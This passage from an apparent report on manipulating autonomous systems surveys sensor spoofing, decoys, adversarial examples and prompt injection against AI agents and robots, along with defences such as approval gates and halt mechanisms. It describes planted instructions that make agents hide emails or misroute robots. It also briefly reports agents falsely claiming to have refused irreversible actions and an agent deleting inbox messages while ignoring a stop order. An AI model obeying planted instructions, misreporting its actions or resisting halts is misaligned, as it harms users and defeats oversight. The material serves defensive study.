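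Some apparent backups are not independent. Ships broadcast their positions to each other, for example, but those positions also come from satellite navigation. A receiver that uses several satellite systems is harder to deceive, because the spoofer has to imitate them all consistently, but the systems share the same basic weakness. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China’s BeiDou is “Unjammable”* (2026) reports that when an analyst described a military signal of China's BeiDou system as "essentially unjammable", Humphreys replied that BeiDou is "subject to the same physics" as every other system.

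For the delivery drone, a camera check before landing and a limit on sudden shifts may be enough, since the usual loss is a parcel. A system that can do irreversible harm should have to confirm its position from two independent sources before it acts, and should not act if they don't match. This will sometimes stop it unnecessarily, and an adversary can stop it deliberately by jamming, but a cancelled mission is usually easier to recover from than a strike in the wrong place.

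Buyers can test much of this. Shepard and colleagues proposed requiring civil drones above 18 pounds (about 8 kg) to withstand or detect each of four standard attacks in a laboratory. The tests should include a slow attack, because otherwise a system that detects only sudden jumps could pass. Owners should also record any interference while the system is in service. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that logs each symptom and the aircraft's location at the time, which helps to distinguish an attack from a faulty receiver.

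### Radar, lidar and cameras

Radar and lidar measure distance by sending out a pulse of radio waves or laser light and timing its echo. Light takes 200 billionths of a second to reach a car 30 m away and return. If a false pulse arrives after half that time, the sensor registers an object at 15 m. An adversary can use false echoes to make a nonexistent obstacle appear, or interfere with real echoes to hide an actual obstacle. Varying the timing of the pulses unpredictably makes false echoes harder to match, but it doesn't stop an adversary from swamping the sensor. A bright light can similarly blind a camera, and a projected image can look like a solid object on camera.

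False readings can be deadly even without an adversary, as with the non-existent missile on the Patriot's display in 2003.

Combining different types of sensors helps, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose an adversary has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each of a car's sensors.

| The car brakes if an obstacle appears to | Chance that a false obstacle stops it | Chance that it misses a hidden obstacle |
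|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| Both of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose which error to make more likely. Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle protects pedestrians but makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car on a fast road. A third sensor reduces the worse of the two risks.

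These figures depend on the sensors failing independently. Fog can weaken a camera and a lidar together, and a capable adversary may attack several sensors at once. Bhatti and Humphreys treat a ship's radar and acoustic sensors as trustworthy, but note that both can be deceived and that a fuller analysis would consider a coordinated attack on all of them. Adding sensors also doesn't help when all of their readings are correct, as when a thief puts a real kite in the drone's path.

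## Checking whether its behaviour can be manipulated

A delivery drone can pass every test of its software and sensors and still lose its parcel to the thief with the kite. To find such weaknesses, a reviewer has to ask how the system responds to accurate information, and who could create the circumstances that trigger each response.

### Fixed rules and decoys

Fixed rules are the easiest to exploit, because an adversary can often work them out by watching. In 1943 the German navy began using a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Allied ships soon began towing noisemakers, and the torpedoes steered towards those instead. The torpedo's microphones worked and the noise was real, but the rule treated any loud noise of that kind as a ship. The decoys also interfered with the ships' own sonar.

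A weapon that homes in on radars, such as the Harpy, has a similar weakness, because a cheap transmitter can imitate a radar's signals. The enemy may only want to waste the weapon, but if the transmitter is beside a hospital, the weapon will strike civilians while working normally.

Decoys can also use up a defender's ammunition. Suppose a battery has 20 interceptors, never misses, and fires one at every approaching drone. If an attacker sends ten armed drones, the battery will shoot them all down. If the attacker adds 30 unarmed drones that look the same, the battery can hit only 20 of the 40, and on average five armed drones get through.

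Civilian machines can also be manipulated. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, which took no technical skill. People can also use programs to manipulate other programs, as the trader charged over the 2010 flash crash allegedly did by placing misleading orders.

A reviewer can list each important response and ask what it would be worth to somebody who set it off on purpose.

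| Response | What sets it off | What an adversary gains | A rule that gives less away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone lands when something blocks it | A kite | The parcel | Fly back the way it came |
| The taxi stops when an object is on it | A traffic cone | A blocked road | Stop, and call a nearby attendant |
| The weapon attacks anything that transmits like a radar | A cheap transmitter | A wasted weapon, or a strike in the wrong place | Also require a matching camera image |

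### Why small changes can fool learned perception

A system that learned to recognise objects from examples has no written rule to inspect, but an adversary can still work out what it responds to. The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a classifier's inputs are 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a score above zero means "vehicle". An adversary adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each of the others. Every change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so together they add 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. A score of −0.5 becomes 0.5, and the classifier reports a vehicle, although each brightness value has changed by only a hundredth of its range.

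Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundred times less. A classifier can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of every change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are vulnerable to small changes in their input because, despite their many layers, they often respond to such changes almost as a simple weighted sum would. In their best-known example, a change too small to see made a network label a photo of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

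The comparison with a weighted sum holds only for small changes to a particular image, because the effective weights differ from one image to the next. It is also only part of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks also rely on faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell objects apart. Making a network less sensitive to these patterns can therefore reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

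Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) note in *CHAI* that attacks based on small changes often fail outdoors, because distance, glare and camera noise alter every pixel by more than the attacker did. Attackers can compensate by making larger changes that work from many angles. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) gives the example of a model turtle whose markings made vision software classify it as a rifle.

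Other researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their own classifier, which processed one frame at a time, misread the sign in 85% of the frames. However, a commercial car can also compare successive frames and use a map that shows where the stop signs are. Visible changes can therefore work outdoors, at least against simple software, though invisible ones seldom do. A better camera would not prevent the error, because the camera already records the stickers correctly.

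Eckersley concluded that armed forces should avoid machine learning wherever an adversary can influence the input. Armed forces have not followed this advice, which would rule out most battlefield uses because the enemy controls how its own vehicles look. Eckersley's warning about access has held up better. A network is much easier to fool if the attacker can examine its insides, and the drones that came down intact in Zaporizhzhia carried an unencrypted computer.

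### How a weak player beat KataGo

An adversary can also exploit a system through a series of legal, fully visible moves. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that this program won more than 97% of its games while KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

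The second program was poor at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and competent players rarely create such positions. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

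In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The researchers devised the other two: the second was repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and the third was a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations on the ring.

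Go is a favourable case for the defender, because the rules never change and the program can practise millions of games. If the defences failed there, the owner of a drone or a weapon shouldn't assume that excellent average performance means the system has no exploitable weakness. An adversary needs to find only one situation that the system handles badly, even if the system is better overall.

### Instructions and data in the same text

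An AI agent built on a language model has a more basic weakness because it receives data and commands through the same channel. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares this to the old American telephone network, where the tones that controlled a call travelled on the same line as the callers' voices, so anyone who whistled the right note could control the switch. Telephone companies fixed the problem in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

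Databases had a similar flaw, which let attackers enter commands in a form field meant for a name. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. No equivalent fix exists for language models. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts what should come next. Labels can mark who wrote which part, and training can teach the model to give some parts more weight, but this is a learned tendency that nothing enforces.

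In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, an official of Britain's NCSC says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may never go away completely. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority for them.

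Planting instructions in something an agent will read is called *prompt injection*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. One message looks like advertising but contains a passage telling the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent's software combines the user's request and all the emails into one text for the model. If the model follows the planted passage, it produces a command to mark the deadline message as read. The email service carries out the command because the agent has permission to do this. The user then receives a summary that omits the deadline.

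Nobody broke into the account, and the advertisement really was in the inbox. Marking a message as read is also easy to undo, so a check that stops only irreversible actions would allow it, even though the missed deadline may be permanent.

### How often planted instructions work

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. An attack generally counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

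Newer models resist these attacks better. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, turned the best attacks into a standard test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single try and 1.0% within 15 tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, reports 8.5% within 15 tries, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so their results are only roughly comparable.

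These were fixed attacks, however, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and still fall to new ones. It also reports tests in which attackers adapted to Claude models:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Success per try | Success per try with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
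| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Attacks on the same model can succeed 0.07% or 57% of the time, depending on the task and the attacker, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier who quotes a single figure.

The 57% arose because a filter passes requests it flags as possibly involving hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in that test worked on the older model, and none worked in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made another kind easier. Buyers should therefore ask for tests of the whole product, including whatever takes over when the main model does not handle a request.

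A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per try | 15 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts at an attack aren't independent in practice. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes, an attack on an agent controlling a screen worked 17.8% of the time on the first try and had worked at least once by the 200th try in 78.6% of cases. If the tries had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98% by the 20th. Some situations evidently resist an attack however often the attacker repeats it. In the extreme case, an attack always works on one setup in a hundred and never on the others. Its average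 success rate is 1%, but repeating it a hundred times against one setup still gives only a 1% chance of success.

That helps the owner of a single agent, but not the public as a whole. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each inbox's agent has a 1% chance of following the email's instructions, ten will do so on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

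### Signs that robots can read

Robots and vehicles are beginning to use models that interpret both images and text, so a printed sign can now manipulate them in the way a sentence planted in an email can manipulate an AI assistant. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a table with baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a paper note. They asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. Notes written to redirect the plan did so in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, while a harmless greeting in the same place never did.

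Notes worded like ordinary labels had no effect, but notes worded as if they came from an operator or a safety system redirected GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. Those two models were redirected more often when the robot had a more explicit sorting rule, perhaps because there was then a rule for the note to replace.

Samarakoon and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mentioned the note in its reasoning in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, which gives its overall compliance rate of 27%. Qwen mentioned the note in 24.2% of trials and complied in only 20.7% of those. A model can therefore seem safe because it overlooks signs, and a later version that reads them better could be easier to redirect.

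Burbano and colleagues tested signs on drones and vehicles. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone choosing between a clear roof and one covered in debris always chose the clear one. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof saying it was safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. Printed signs worked at least 87% of the time on a small real robotic vehicle. One sign held up in front of a simulated driver worked only after the researchers changed its colours. They found effective signs by testing many versions on the target model, which an attacker could also do if the model is on public sale.

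### Whether laboratory attacks work in the field

Sceptics can fairly object that these experiments favour the attacker. Competition entrants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues say their results are not estimates of real attack rates. Anthropic's adaptive attackers practised on the same tasks used in the test. In Samarakoon's study no robot moved, and all three models are now old. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) treats its success rates as an upper limit because its tests gave the text directly to the model instead of through a camera.

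The objection is strongest for attacks that depend on precise pixel values, but weak for the traffic cones and for decoys, which have worked in war since at least 1943. Prompt injection falls in between, though it has already worked on commercial products. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, leak its user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no customers who had been harmed.

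Laboratory tests can also understate the danger. The competition allowed attackers only one exchange with the agent, whereas a real attacker might send a series of messages and adapt to the replies. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and repeated attempts may expose them, but they can wait months for a good opportunity. For a system that could do permanent harm, even a 1% success rate in the field would be far too high.

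### Whether a person would have refused

Scharre thought that people have some natural resistance to manipulation because they can ignore orders that make no sense. Current models have gained some of this resistance. OpenAI tested agents on a browsing task in an environment with no internet connection and a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. The drop is impressive because OpenAI designed the test to provoke failures, but the test covers only one kind of situation.

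False claims of authority remain a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. People make this mistake too. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong suspected fraud after receiving a message about a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with fakes of senior colleagues and paid out about $25 million.

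A competent attacker also avoids absurd orders. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal work, like marking an email as read. A human assistant might do that without question if the request seemed to come from the boss. But people would rarely mistake a stranger's advertisement for a request from the boss, and a thousand human assistants wouldn't all fall for the same one. Scharre's claim therefore holds up better for the source of an order than for its content.

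### What the defences can do

*Adversarial training* means attacking a model during training and teaching it to respond correctly. OpenAI did this with an automated attacker, and the share of planted instructions that its models resisted in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. But KataGo also resisted the attacks it had trained on, so the most important test of a model is against an attacker its developers have never used.

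*Certified bounds* replace testing with proof. For the simple classifier above, moving every input by up to 0.01 can't shift the score by more than 1, so no such change can reverse a score of 1.5. For deep networks, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described a method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

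R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For p = 84% it is about 1, so noise of 0.5 gives R = 0.5. The share p is itself an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a small, known chance of error.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Turning one colour value of a single pixel from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which is outside the guarantee, and a sticker is far outside it. Even at R = 0.5, the method could certify correct labels for only 49% of images in a standard test. Other methods give guarantees for small patches, and Burbano and colleagues suggest that these might be extended to signs. Guarantees are harder to give for language, because nobody has a good measure of how much two sentences differ in meaning.

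*Filters* try to detect or remove planted text. When Samarakoon and colleagues covered all text in the image before the model received it, no attack succeeded. Telling GPT-4o to ignore written instructions still let 6.7% of attacks succeed, and having it check its own plan let 4.1% succeed. Covering text is an excellent defence for a robot that never needs to read, but a robot that sorts medicines by their labels couldn't do its job without reading them. A self-driving car may also have to obey a handwritten sign held by a road worker, and no list of trusted people could include every road worker in advance.

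*Separating trusted instructions from untrusted content* is meant to recreate the telephone companies' second channel. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the task using only the user's request. Another model reads the emails or web pages but can't take any action, and ordinary software controls where the information it extracts may go. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

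With that design, the advertisement could not have made the agent mark the deadline message as read, because the plan contained no such step. It might still have caused the reading model to describe the deadline as unimportant. Separation protects the agent's choice of actions better than the accuracy of the information it relies on. It also fails when a user says "do whatever this email asks", because the untrusted text then becomes the instruction.

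*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that only summarises email can be allowed to read messages but not to mark, send or delete them. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises organisations to limit which systems an AI can reach and which actions it can trigger. Least privilege is the most dependable of these defences because it works even when the model is completely fooled. Its weakness is that most of the agents people want must be able both to read private data and to act for their users, and Anthropic notes that any agent able to do both is exposed.

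### Whether unpredictability helps

Scharre's dilemma is that operators must be able to predict a system to control it, but an enemy who can predict it can exploit it. Deliberate randomness avoids this dilemma for some choices. Suppose a guard drone has ten equally good patrol routes and picks one at random each night. A thief who has to guess the route has a one in ten chance of being right. The owner loses nothing, because every route stays inside the fence and ends at the charging station.

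Randomness is less useful when the adversary can easily try again. If the delivery drone chose at random between landing, hovering and turning back, a thief with a kite would succeed one time in three, but would have an 87% chance of at least one success in five tries. Randomness also should not be used when only one response is acceptable. A car that braked for pedestrians nine times out of ten would be harder to stop with a cardboard figure, but it would be too dangerous to allow on the road.

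David Danks, then a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that nobody in a military chain of command would want a truly unpredictable weapon, because whoever deployed it would be responsible for its failures.

The choice is also less balanced than the dilemma suggests, because a system can be unpredictable to its owner and still be easy to exploit. KataGo's developers did not foresee the ring attack, but an adversary found it by automated search. The same is true of language-model agents, because an attacker can use a method that works one time in fifty, whereas the owner needs to know what the agent will do nearly every time. Making a system harder to understand therefore hurts the owner more than the attacker.

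A better approach is to assume that attackers know the rule and to choose one they would gain little from exploiting. If a delivery drone always flies home when something blocks its path, a thief can predict what it will do but can only delay the delivery. Reviewers can test this by giving the rules to a team acting as attackers and asking what they could gain.

Some tasks have no such rule. A weapon built to attack radars must strike when it detects one, and an enemy who knows this can always try to place a radar where the weapon should not strike. Secrecy and extra sensors make this harder, and Danks thinks the realistic aim is to make deception take more effort than it is worth. That may be enough when a successful deception would only waste a missile, but not when a single strike in the wrong place could start a war, because an enemy who wants that war would make almost any effort to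 cause the strike.

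## Limiting the system and keeping a way to stop it

A determined enemy is likely to get past some defence eventually, so designers should assume that an attack has succeeded and limit the harm it can still do. The most dependable limits are those that an attacker inside the system can't change.

### Limits that survive a break-in

The simplest safeguard is to make the system less hazardous. A two-kilogram drone will do less damage in a crash than a twenty-kilogram one, and an office agent that prepares payments for someone else to send can't empty the account by itself. Such limits help even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but they usually make the system somewhat less useful.

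The owner can also limit the system's time, area, targets and number of actions. A drone that flies at 60 km/h on a 20-minute battery can reach any point within 20 km, an area of about 1,260 km². With a five-minute battery it can reach only about 80 km², because the area grows with the square of the flight time. The battery still limits the drone's range if someone hacks its software. A boundary stored in the navigation software is much weaker, because a hacker can delete it and a spoofer can make the drone calculate that it is still inside.

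A spending limit enforced by the bank holds even if an attacker controls an AI agent, and so does a list of permitted recipients that the agent can't edit. An owner who runs many copies of an agent needs a limit on their combined activity as well as on each copy, since 500 copies that may each send ten emails can send 5,000 between them.

### What a person adds

Some irreversible actions are part of the system's job, so no limit can rule them out, but the owner can require a person to approve them. Scharre distinguishes three roles people have in attacks with today's weapons. An *essential operator* does something the weapon needs in order to work, such as steering it. A *moral agent* judges whether the attack is justified. A *fail-safe* steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

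On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, one American crew filled all three roles while steering a weapon by its onboard camera towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

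Scharre expects machines to take over much of the operator's role, often with better accuracy, but thinks the other two roles are far harder to automate. He uses C-RAM as a model, an American system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars find and track incoming rounds. Its computer does the aiming and marks out zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A person still has to confirm that each target is a real rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then press a button to authorise the shot.

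The computer tracks aircraft more reliably than a person could, but the person can react to something the designers didn't foresee. Having to press the button for each shot also keeps one error from automatically leading to many more. But an operator who has approved a thousand correct shots may approve the next without really checking it, as the Patriot crews' trust in their system shows. Approval also takes time, so at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with modes that can fire without it.

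### Approval gates in software agents

An approval gate does for an AI agent what the button does for C-RAM. The language model produces a request, such as to send a file to an address, and ordinary software controls whether it is carried out. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks, in which the software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows actions on a low-risk list, and asks a person about the rest. The lists depend on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do.

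*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three levels of permission for an AI agent. The agent may read, search and calculate freely. It may take reversible actions, such as changing a file, if it notifies the user, who can then undo them. It must wait for approval before it deletes data, sends money or publishes anything.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts the model in one process and the software that carries out its actions in another, with a validator between them that the model can't alter. Before a destructive action, the system saves the current state so that it can roll back. It refers irreversible actions that affect the outside world to a person. Fokou tested the system as if an attacker already controlled the model, by sending malicious requests straight to the validator. It blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks and no legitimate requests. That is a strong result, but Fokou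 designed both the system and the test, and a real attacker would search for the kinds of request the system misses.

The gate has to be outside the model because a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The gate also has to hold the password or key that the action requires, because an agent that held it could contact the service directly and bypass the gate. *Guarded Commits* (2026) applies this to software development, where the irreversible step is merging new code into the protected main version. In its design, only a component that checks for a valid approval holds the credential for merging.

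A gate on irreversible actions can prevent harm even when manipulation of the model succeeds. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely accused agents of mistakes, and many agents undid correct work. A gate cut this damage by about 72%, even though the agents still often accepted the false accusation.

Gates work less well for effects outside the owner's systems, which restoring a snapshot cannot undo. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* still counts sending email as recoverable, while Fokou is more cautious about sent emails and calls to outside services.

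A series of harmless-looking steps can also add up to a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a gate that examines only this step has no basis for blocking it.

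One solution is a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions without asking anyone, the share of cases in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### How often people approve the wrong thing

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people notice such requests. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four designs of approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

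| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

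With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They approved far fewer when given more information, although it took longer to read. The summary outperformed the full log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this advantage is uncertain because the range of plausible values included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

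Yan (2026) obtained similar results in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study of 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

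Some of the seven actions were fairly harmless. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that call raises the share blocked to 68%. But 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, much less than Hossain's volunteers spent with any of the four screens.

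Another group set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the seven actions, although the "never" rules stopped everything they covered. Banning an irreversible action is therefore better than requiring approval for it when the system has no legitimate need to take it.

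People are even less likely to notice an attack when no prompt draws their attention to a decision. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. The most effective warnings interrupted the work and were quick to check.

Experts do better in some other studies. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

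In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, when AI advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials, compared with 18.2% for 702 young members of the public with some university education. The rates were 3.9% and 9.0% when trials with correct advice are included in the total.

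The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they had also done much better in the practice rounds, and the public took the test three years earlier. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, though that figure may include people whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues also describe a fatal case of distrust in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their own combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

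In both studies, people formed their own judgment before they saw the machine's. An approval prompt shows people the agent's request first, which may partly explain why they approve so many bad requests. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but it would be easy to have reviewers write down what the agent should do next before they see its request.

Neither Hossain nor Yan tested what happens after hundreds of approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched off approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users are trying to finish their own work while supervising the agent. Many products also offer an "always allow" button, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction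 Problem* (2026) notes that each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking.

A system that asks for approval too often can be less safe than one that asks rarely, because its reviewer may tire and miss dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, 20 of them irreversible, and one of those 20 is malicious. A reviewer who checks only those 20 might catch it 75% of the time, while one who checks all 200 might catch it 45% of the time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, but doesn't test it on people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, still treats the decline in attention as a hypothesis.

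In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervision made participants less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, although they paid less attention to anything outside the agent's chosen path. An owner can test their own reviewer by occasionally inserting a fake request that the reviewer should refuse. If a single wrong approval could kill someone, catching 75% of bad requests is far too few for approval to be the main defence.

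### Stopping a system that is already running

A halt command must work even when the system doesn't follow instructions. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A dependable halt for an agent works outside the model, by ending the program and cancelling its logins with the bank or email service. For a machine, it cuts the power to the motors or weapons through a circuit that the main computer doesn't control.

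According to Scharre, today's supervised defensive weapons are on ships, bases or vehicles with people present. The controls are wired in, and the crew can physically disable the weapon. A distant operator can act only through software, so an attacker who takes over the weapon may also be able to block the command to stop it.

Automatic shutdown works even if nobody notices a problem. The system stops when it has run for too long, left its permitted area, taken too many actions or received conflicting sensor readings. A simple timer on a separate chip is hard to hack. But an adversary can set off some of these triggers, so the owner must make sure that stopping is safe.

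An adversary can jam the link that operators use to halt an autonomous system remotely, or hijack it to send their own commands. Removing the link prevents this hijacking but leaves operators unable to stop the system.

A rough calculation shows when the link is worth having. Let *a* be the chance that an adversary hijacks it, and *f* the chance that the system goes wrong in some other way. The harm is *D* if nobody can stop the system and *d* if the operator can. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, the expected harm is *aD* + *fd* with the link and *fD* without it, so the link is better if

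a < f × (1 − d/D).

If f is 4%, D is 200 wrongful engagements and d is 50, the link is worth having as long as the chance of hijacking is below 3%. If the adversary would jam the halt command half the time, the threshold falls to 1.5%.

Scharre thinks it is usually better to keep the communications link, and calls it a "strange choice" to make a weapon fully autonomous out of fear of hacking. Cutting the link closes one route for hackers, but malware can still get into the weapon during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and without the link no one can retake control.

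Designers can also make the link less dangerous by using a separate receiver, with its own key, that accepts only a halt command. Someone who hijacked it could stop the system but not redirect it. This design has little downside if stopping is safe, and it removes most of the harm that *a* represents in the formula.

If a system runs until it receives a halt command, an adversary can keep it running by jamming the signal. The designer can prevent this by letting the system run only while it keeps receiving fresh, authenticated permission, perhaps once a minute. Jamming then interrupts the mission, and how serious the interruption is depends on what the system does when permission runs out.

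### What to do when contact is lost

*Lost-link behaviour* is what a remotely supervised system is set to do when it loses contact with its operator. Behaviour that is sensible for one machine can be terrible for another.

| Behaviour | Delivery drone | Road vehicle | Loitering weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
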